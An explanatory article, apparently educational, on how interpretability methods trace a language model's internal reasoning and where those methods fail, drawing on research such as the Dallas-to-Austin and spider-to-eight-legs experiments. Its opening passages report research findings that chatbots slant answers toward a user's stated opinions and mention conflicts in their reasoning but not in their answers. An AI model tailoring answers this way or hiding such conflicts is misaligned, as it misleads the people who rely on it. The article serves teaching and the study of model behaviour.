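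Gema and colleagues' results raise a related worry about what a model includes in its answer. Suppose a pupil has often told a chatbot that King Harold was a poor commander, and then asks why he lost the Battle of Hastings. The answer might describe his haste and his tired army but leave out the skill of the Norman cavalry. The account would be slanted even if every sentence matched a history book, and to notice this the pupil would have to know what else the model could have included. Not all tailoring of this kind is bad. One of the preferences in the study was for answers suited to a novice, and a good tutor adapts to a novice without saying so.

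Some useful warnings appear in a model's written reasoning but not in the answer the pupil sees. Luo and colleagues gave models documents arguing for wrong answers, then compared the models' written reasoning with what they told the user. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification given with the answer, while Claude did the opposite. A pupil using one of the first three could therefore learn something by reading the reasoning, if the chatbot shows it.

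Pupils can also run a simple hint test by asking the question in a new chat with the memory switched off, once without giving an opinion and once with the opposite opinion. They can repeat each version a few times, because the chatbot's wording varies even when the question stays the same. If its explanation of Harold's defeat changes with the opinion in the question, the pupil should consult a history book.

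## What interpretability methods can show about a model's reasoning

A pupil can test a chatbot by repeating a question with a different opinion in it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also examine its internal computation, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers use several methods to answer different questions about this computation.

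A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. For each token, it keeps a list of typically several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. After the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token, and after the last, it determines the probabilities for the next token. Interpretability researchers mostly study the lists in between.

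### What a probe can read

Probing tests whether a particular piece of information can be read from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might use it to find out whether a model registers that a sentence is about the past.

1. Run the model on a few thousand sentences that people have labelled as past or present, and record the activations **a** at one layer.
2. Fit a simple classifier, the probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results: score = **w** · **a** + *b*. A positive score means "past".
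3. Try the probe on new sentences.

If a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict tense from a model's activations much better than guessing, the activations contain the tense in a form that a simple calculation can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of language networks.

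Researchers have also looked for human concepts in chess programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent positions using concepts that people have no names for. But low accuracy is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a way that a simple probe misses.

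A good score has a different weakness, which a tiny network can illustrate. Its inputs are the latitude *L* and the population *N* of a European town. It keeps both numbers as activations, then calculates the height of the noon Sun at the June solstice, in degrees:

height = 113.4 − *L* + 0 × *N*

A probe can read the population perfectly from the second activation, even though the population makes no difference to the answer. Anyone can see this in a network this small, but nobody can in a model with billions of parameters. The probe's score doesn't help, because it is equally high whether or not the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) therefore treats probing as a method that detects information but leaves open how the model uses it.

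### What changes when researchers replace a value

Activation patching can show whether the model uses the information, because it alters the activations and measures the effect on the answer.

1. Run the model on question A and record its activations.
2. Run it on question B, which is similar but has a different answer.
3. Run B again, but replace some of its activations with the ones recorded for A.
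4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the answer to A.

In the tiny network, copying a latitude of 50 degrees into the run for a town at 45 degrees lowers the answer from 68.4 to 63.4. Copying the population does not change the answer. Patching therefore distinguishes an activation that affects the answer from one that doesn't, even though a probe can read both equally well.

For a language model, researchers can express the effect as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

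effect = [P(A's answer | B, patched) − P(A's answer | B)] ÷ [P(A's answer | A) − P(A's answer | B)]

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 when asked for the capital of France and 0.02 when asked for the capital of Italy. If patching raises the second probability to 0.68, the effect is the increase of 0.66 divided by the original difference of 0.88, or 75 per cent.

This supports a causal claim because the two runs of question B are identical except for the replaced values, so any change in the probabilities must come from those values. Experiments on people can rarely be controlled this closely.

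How much a researcher can learn from a swap depends on how much they replace. Replacing everything in the final layer is bound to change the answer, so the researcher learns nothing from it. If replacing a small part of a middle layer causes the same change, the researcher has located something the answer depends on. The replaced values might still represent France, the French language or Paris itself, and telling these apart takes further swaps with different questions. A swap that has no effect can also mislead, since a model may hold the same information in two places.

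### Splitting activations into features

To replace a single concept, researchers first have to find it. They can rarely find it in a single activation, because most activations respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has activations at each token. It does this by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, and letting the directions overlap.

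Two activations can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. The sheet has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The network's reading for each concept is how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are cos 120°, or −0.5, which the network can cut off at zero. If the first two are present together, they interfere and both readings drop to 0.5. This works well when few concepts are present at once, as is usual in text, where a sentence about the seasons rarely also involves compilers or stomach ulcers.

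If models do store concepts this way, separating them requires a method that looks for many overlapping directions and expects few to be active. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a model's recorded activations. Its first half turns the activations **a** into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction **â**. Training reduces this loss:

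loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises long descriptions, with a weight, λ, that the researchers choose. If 20 features leave an error of 1.0 and 50 features leave an error of 0.4, the losses at λ = 0.1 are 3.0 and 5.4, so training favours the shorter description. At λ = 0.01 the losses are 1.2 and 0.9, so training favours the longer one. The researchers therefore partly decide how finely the method divides up a model's concepts. Many versions penalise the total strength of the features instead of their number, because a count changes in whole-number jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow.

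People or other models name each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which it is most active. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when text or images concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. Those examples support the claim that the feature is correlated with the bridge. When Anthropic fixed the feature at a high strength, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things, which supports the stronger claim that the feature influences what the model writes.

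### How Dallas leads to Austin

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one another and to the answer. A list of features leaves out these connections. Building a graph takes four steps.

1. Researchers train transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes what enters a hard-to-read part of a layer and predicts what comes out, using features as the intermediate step. The transcoders then stand in for those parts of the model.
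2. They run the prompt and list the active features.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one, which is roughly its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They discard the weak connections and group features with related meanings.

The result is a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. Because the diagram describes a model with substitute parts, researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original model.

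In the standard example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city features made "Austin" the most likely next token. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the one through Texas.

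If the graph is right, replacing Texas with another state in the intermediate step should make the model name that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

The correct answer alone could not have shown that the model used such a step, because "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many texts and a model might link them without representing Texas. If the model had only made that link, the swap should not have made it answer "Sacramento." The experiment therefore shows that the model reached its answer at least partly by combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

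The traced step gives people a reason to expect correct answers to questions they haven't tested. A model that had only learned to link Dallas with Austin might fail when asked about Lubbock, a smaller Texan city, while one that goes through Texas should succeed if it has learned which state Lubbock is in. A record of past answers gives such a reason only when the new questions resemble the old ones.

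But the experiment does not show that Austin is the capital of Texas. If the training texts had all named Houston, the same two steps would have led to "Houston", and the swap to California would have worked just as well. The researchers could tell that the answer was correct only because they already knew the capital of Texas. Tracing a process can show that a model combined its facts sensibly, but checking whether those facts are true requires an outside source, such as an atlas.

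### Reading concepts partway through with the Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes a lot of work for each prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a quicker method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At any token and layer, the J-lens gives a ranked list of words that the activations there make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

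The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes one number in an earlier layer. With one activation per layer, the table would have a single entry. If raising the earlier activation by 0.01 raised the final one by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another, the slopes would be 2 and 4, and the J-lens would use their average, 3. For a real model, Anthropic's researchers averaged the whole table over 1,000 texts:

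*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂**h**(layer *l*, token *t*)

Here **h** is the residual stream, and *t*′ is either *t* or a later token. The lens multiplies a layer's activations by *J*ₗ and then applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, so a word ranks highly if the activations generally make the model more likely to write it. Including later tokens lets the lens find concepts that the model could mention but is not about to.

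An older method, the logit lens, skips the table and applies the model's final step directly to the earlier layer. Its results are similar near the end of the network but unreadable further back, because not all layers encode a concept in the same way.

The J-lens can reveal steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and in the middle layers the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts, with a randomly chosen substitute each time, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

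Swaps of an intermediate concept, such as "spider", typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of an answer, such as "8", as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then recalls how many legs it has. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should work at the same layers.

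Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, without writing out any steps. The lens's top result was 21, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49, which matches the steps a pupil would write down. The researchers used activation patching to confirm that the answer depended on each value at the depths the lens had indicated. By contrast, an older and smaller model added 36 + 59 using a method no school teaches. The difference suggests that people can't tell in advance whether a model's calculation will look familiar.

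Models can also calculate while writing about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

In a further test, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. This harmed performance on school mathematics problems much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its working. The researchers think the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to carry internally. The result gives METR's view of written reasoning as a scratchpad some support from the model's internals.

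### When the model can read a concept but doesn't use it

The same research includes an example of the gap between reading information and using it. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and gave it different tasks. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout whatever the task. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

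When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The concept was just as readable in the activations during that task, but the model's writing did not depend on it, so anyone who had only read the activations would have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model chose its next words.

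Conversely, a concept missing from the J-lens readout may still play a part in the calculation, in a form the J-lens does not pick up. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage so that its lines break at about the same width, which requires some record of how long the lines are. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the readout and it answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65".

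The researchers also compared the lens with a probe-like method that averages the activations from prompts implying the same hidden concept. They split each averaged pattern into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-lens directions later in the network. Most of each averaged pattern therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

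Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess these results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds the swaps of hidden steps more persuasive than most of the other evidence, because the swapped concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. It also describes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, in which swapping the hidden step was about as effective as swapping the answer on some prompts. The sceptic's explanation is harder to exclude for those prompts. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely. The review also distinguishes finding the values a model stores from finding how the model computes them. The J-lens finds stored values, so a readout of "spider" does not explain how the model got from webs to spiders.

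Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the lens, the J++ lens. The original relies on an average that some tokens distort by adding too much noise. The new version sorts a layer's activations into groups, calculates a separate table of slopes for each, and learns how much weight to give each group, mostly by discarding those that produce poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. Anyone can explore the readouts for an open-weight Qwen model on the website Neuronpedia.

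These results show that researchers can trace some steps of the reasoning behind some of a model's answers. For example, experiments support the claim that a model went from webs to a spider to eight legs. No one can yet do this for every step of an ordinary chatbot answer.

### Finding chess concepts that people didn't have

These experiments involved concepts people already had, such as Texas and spiders. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people lacked, then tried to teach them to people. They chose this system because it plays chess far better than any person. It is not a language model and can't explain its moves in words.

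AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The researchers began with positions in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61 per cent in games against the weaker. For each position, the researchers recorded the activations along the continuation AlphaZero chose and along ones it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at each step of the continuation

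**v** · **a**(chosen) ≥ **v** · **a**(rejected)

The weights represent something more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues treated each **v** as a candidate concept and collected other positions in which the same **v** separated the chosen continuation from the rejected ones. These positions served as puzzles to illustrate the concept.

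Many candidate concepts were likely to be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. As the student, they picked the most recent version that chose the same moves as the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's puzzles, so that it could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained it to match the final version's moves on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

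Students trained on puzzles for a concept improved much more on unseen puzzles for that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, a student could reach a level that otherwise took 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training. This selection stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters, then measured how well the activations from each set could reconstruct a concept. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining. By these figures, fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

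### What the grandmasters learned

The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

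| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, reported scores of 38 and 44 per cent for this player, which also fit 7 out of 16. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

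Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error seems too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this average, including eight rises and two falls, have a standard error of at least 0.3. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging but could plausibly be due to chance.

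The study also did not include grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves, but think top players are less prone to this because such players routinely search for odd moves anyway. The test with earlier versions of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for machines than for people.

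In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White gave up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stood better because the pawn's advance had weakened the defences of Black's king; without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. On the concept this puzzle illustrated, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and described one of the ideas as useful but "not natural".

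The scores measure how often the players chose AlphaZero's move, so they can't show on their own that the move was good. Strong players or a different chess program can check this independently by playing on from the position with the pawn advanced and from the one with the pawn on its starting square, then comparing how White fares. They don't need to know anything about **v** or trust AlphaZero. Unless one side can force checkmate, a few games won't prove which move is better, but enough of them give good evidence.

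The researchers found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them, so they taught with examples instead. This method suits a grandmaster, who can work out from a handful of positions what makes a plan succeed. Few twelve-year-olds could learn this way, and the method is unnecessary for teaching the seasons because a teacher can already explain the idea and give the evidence for it.

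## What interpretability methods cannot show

Researchers traced the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and from webs to a spider to eight legs, on prompts where their methods worked well. But in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That share may rise as the tools improve. Mathematics and logic set other limits that better tools can't remove, though the mathematical ones depend on assumptions that real models may not meet.

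### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes a copy of the model in which transcoders replace some of the original parts. The transcoders don't reproduce the original activations exactly, so researchers add the difference back as an error term. Error terms influence the answer as features do, but nobody knows what they represent. When much of the influence on an answer passes through error terms, the graph explains little of that answer.

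The graphs also do not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, for example from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce "Austin". They hold fixed which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they can show that information about Dallas arrived but not why the model attended to that word. They also include only active features, so they omit any feature the model had to suppress to reach its answer.

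Each graph covers a single prompt, and an explanation that fits one prompt may fail on the next. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe can produce some behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish between a circuit that matches the whole network on the inputs tested and one that matches it on every possible input, which is a far stronger claim. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested circuits in small image-recognition networks that had passed the usual comparison on sample images, and found that even tiny changes to the images could make the circuits disagree with the network.

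### A web agent that invents search boxes

Most of the successful examples use short prompts with one-word answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tried the methods on something closer to ordinary work, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, carrying out tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, when it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

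A probe could often predict these mistakes before the model had written any tokens. Given one invented action and one valid one, it would rank them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, the number of mistakes in 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96.

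This is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model invents search boxes. The correction lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions, which suggests that the direction was partly tied to the format. They also looked for a compact group of components responsible for the mistakes. Their best attempt, which strengthened the attention components in one layer and weakened other parts of three layers, corrected only 8.9 per cent of the mistakes. With ready-made sparse autoencoders, they found no interpretable features that guided the invented actions.

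The cause of the model's choice also varied from step to step. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the model's internal record of the action list, the choice changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same value and could recover it from its history. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, and such pairs were hard to construct here. When the researchers removed the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and after a single step the two runs were no longer comparable.

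The study shows that people can predict and correct a fault without understanding it. It covers one small model and one type of error, so it doesn't show that explaining agents is impossible. A long tutoring conversation is more like the agent's task than like the Dallas prompt, because the chatbot's reply can depend on anything the pupil wrote earlier.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

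Some published explanations may describe nothing real. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to follow the task. A scan measures thousands of spots, and if each of 10,000 has one chance in 1,000 of looking active by accident, about ten will. The researchers had deliberately left out the standard correction for these false positives.

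*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. A network with random parameters is a simple example. It has learned nothing, so any mechanism that researchers find in it must come from their method or from the input. The paper collects reports of probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that produced plausible results on random networks. One of these studies, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), found that automatic scores for how well a short description fits a feature did not distinguish trained from random transformers, the type of network behind language models.

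Features in a random network can look meaningful because the network still preserves information about its input. It turns the word "bridge" into much the same numbers each time, so a feature can respond to "bridge" without any training. A good description of that feature is accurate but doesn't show what a network learned from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control that takes account of this.

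1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record its score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Give a network of the same design random parameters and repeat the whole analysis. Do this *B* times.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If there are *k* of them, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

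The paper tried this on BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. Probes at every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network. By the usual standard of beating chance, the researchers would have reported that BERT represents sentiment throughout. When probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

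A control can also support a finding. In a small model, Pythia-160m, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word representations accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced that to about 38 per cent by the end, whereas the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained.

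Showing that a probe beats guessing rules out very little without further controls. Randomising every layer but keeping the trained word representations tests whether the trained layers add anything to those representations. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would find a pattern in noise. Probing partly trained copies of the model shows when the information the probe detects appeared during training.

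### One behaviour, several circuits

The results of even a well-controlled experiment on a trained network may fit more than one explanation of how it works. Such an explanation claims that the network follows some algorithm and that particular components carry it out, and the evidence can leave either claim unsettled. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand.

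The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. Six components each compute a value from these inputs, and the network combines the six values with "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values it combines are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | What it computes | Value when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ | 0 |
| *v*₂ | *x*₁ | 1 |
| *v*₃ | *x*₁ | 1 |
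| *v*₄ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ | 1 |
| *v*₅ | *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ | 1 |
| *v*₆ | *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂ | 0 |

Four of the values are 1, so the output is 0, the same as *x*₂. The output equals *x*₂ for every other input too, because *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and *v*₆ is always 0.

Suppose researchers look for a circuit by setting the other components to 0 and checking that the output stays the same. One team keeps only *v*₁ and reports that the network copies *x*₂ and ignores *x*₁. Another keeps *v*₂ and *v*₄ and reports that the network compares the two inputs, then uses *x*₁ to undo the comparison:

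*v*₂ ⊕ *v*₄ = *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂

Both circuits give the right output for every input, and neither contains an unnecessary component. Yet the two teams disagree about whether the network uses *x*₁. Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable, meaning that the observations can't determine the answer. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, researchers found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

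Preferring the smaller circuit would favour *v*₁ here, but that rule doesn't always work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler network, in which components *A* and *B* both copy an input *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component is sufficient when the other is set to 0. The two circuits are symmetric and the same size, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

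A different experiment can tell these circuits apart. If *X* is set to 0 and *A* is forced to 1, the whole network outputs 1, but a circuit consisting only of *B* predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit with both components gets every case right, so the correct explanation is that the network has two routes and either is enough.

The ambiguity therefore depends on which experiments researchers allow themselves, and more experiments can only narrow the choice. The experiments to run are obvious in this network. In a large model, one component may take over when another fails, and which one does so may vary with the prompt. Nobody has a general way to find the experiments that would separate the remaining explanations. The small examples also don't show how many explanations remain for a particular answer from a large model.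 Until someone has narrowed them down, researchers can honestly report only a set of explanations that fit.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Researchers often choose an algorithm that could solve a task and test whether the model uses it. The test requires a mapping between the model's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm can be mapped onto almost any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

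One of their tasks uses prompts such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", which a model should continue with "Anna". A possible algorithm first determines whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse, then chooses the name accordingly. Here Ben comes first after the full stop, so the order is reversed and the answer is "Anna". If someone changes the algorithm's intermediate value to "same order", it answers "Ben" instead. The researchers make the matching change in the model, using the mapping to find which activations to alter, and check whether the model's answer also changes to "Ben". They repeat this for many prompts and calculate how often the model and the algorithm agree.

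When a separate neural network supplied the mapping, agreement reached 100 per cent on language models with random parameters, which could not do the task. Agreement was almost as high throughout the training of a larger model, including the long period before that model had learned the task. Because the mapping was complex enough to do the task itself, high agreement was not evidence of how the language model worked.

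Sutter and colleagues' theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must form a countable set, as written texts do. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so no information is lost. Every layer must be able to lead to every possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. The researchers give reasons to think these are roughly true of real models, but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. Their experiments with random models suggest that the last assumption is often unnecessary in practice.

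The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, agreement was low. A mapping that had captured the model's method should have worked for any names. Testing a mapping on new examples is therefore a good check, as is comparing its results with those from a random network.

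Another defence is to allow only simple mappings. With linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate the activations, agreement rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The swap from Texas to California was similarly simple, because Lindsey and colleagues turned fixed features up and down and had not trained them to produce "Sacramento". But this defence assumes that models store information in a simple form, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in more complicated ways that a simple mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complicated a mapping can be before it stops being informative.

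### Circuits that are too hard to find

Even if a best circuit exists and researchers would recognise it, they still have to find it. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Better search methods skip most of the subsets, but it is unclear how often they can skip enough to make the search practical.

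Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as a network on one input, if such a circuit exists. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Many related problems are as hard or harder. Keeping the network shallow does not generally help, and for many of the problems even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

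These results concern the worst case. Some networks must be very hard to search, but the ones that training produces might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the difficulties researchers meet in practice suggest otherwise, but their proof does not cover this. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks, and treated every neuron as a separate component. Because language models contain such networks along with attention, the general problem is unlikely to be easier for them, but researchers who look for larger components have less to search.

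Researchers can also settle for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains one component known to be essential, even if some of the others are superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues describe a quick way to find one. In a network with 1,000 components it needs about 10 tests, because each test halves the range in which the essential component can lie. Checking the components one at a time takes 1,000 tests. Repeating that check until removing any single component would break the circuit may take up to a million. Even then the circuit may not be the smallest. In the six-component network, *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both *v*₂ and *v*₃ leaves *v*₁, which gives the right output alone.

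Hadad and colleagues show how much is possible within these limits. They use programs that prove statements about neural networks to guarantee that a circuit stays close to the whole network throughout a region around an image. For an image **x**, the guarantee is that every image **z** within a distance ε of **x** satisfies

‖circuit(**z**) − network(**z**)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest disagreement the researchers will accept. The region contains infinitely many images, so no amount of sampling could establish this. The method works on small vision networks of the kind that specialists use to test such proofs. A guarantee for images near **x** also says nothing about images further away, and nobody has done the same for a model that answers questions about the seasons.

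### The dispute over legible neurons

In autumn 2026, a long essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire revived hopes that the inside of a model is easier to read than most researchers had thought. Cammarata had helped find some of the examples that convinced the field it was hard to read. The most famous was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed such mixtures to superposition, caused by a shortage of space in the network.

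Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this diagnosis was wrong. The last layers of that image network looked incoherent because of faults in its design, and weak tools made them look worse. Improving the design, without changing the network's size or training images, made at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, rather than mixing unrelated things as they should have if a shortage of space caused superposition. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network used several neurons.

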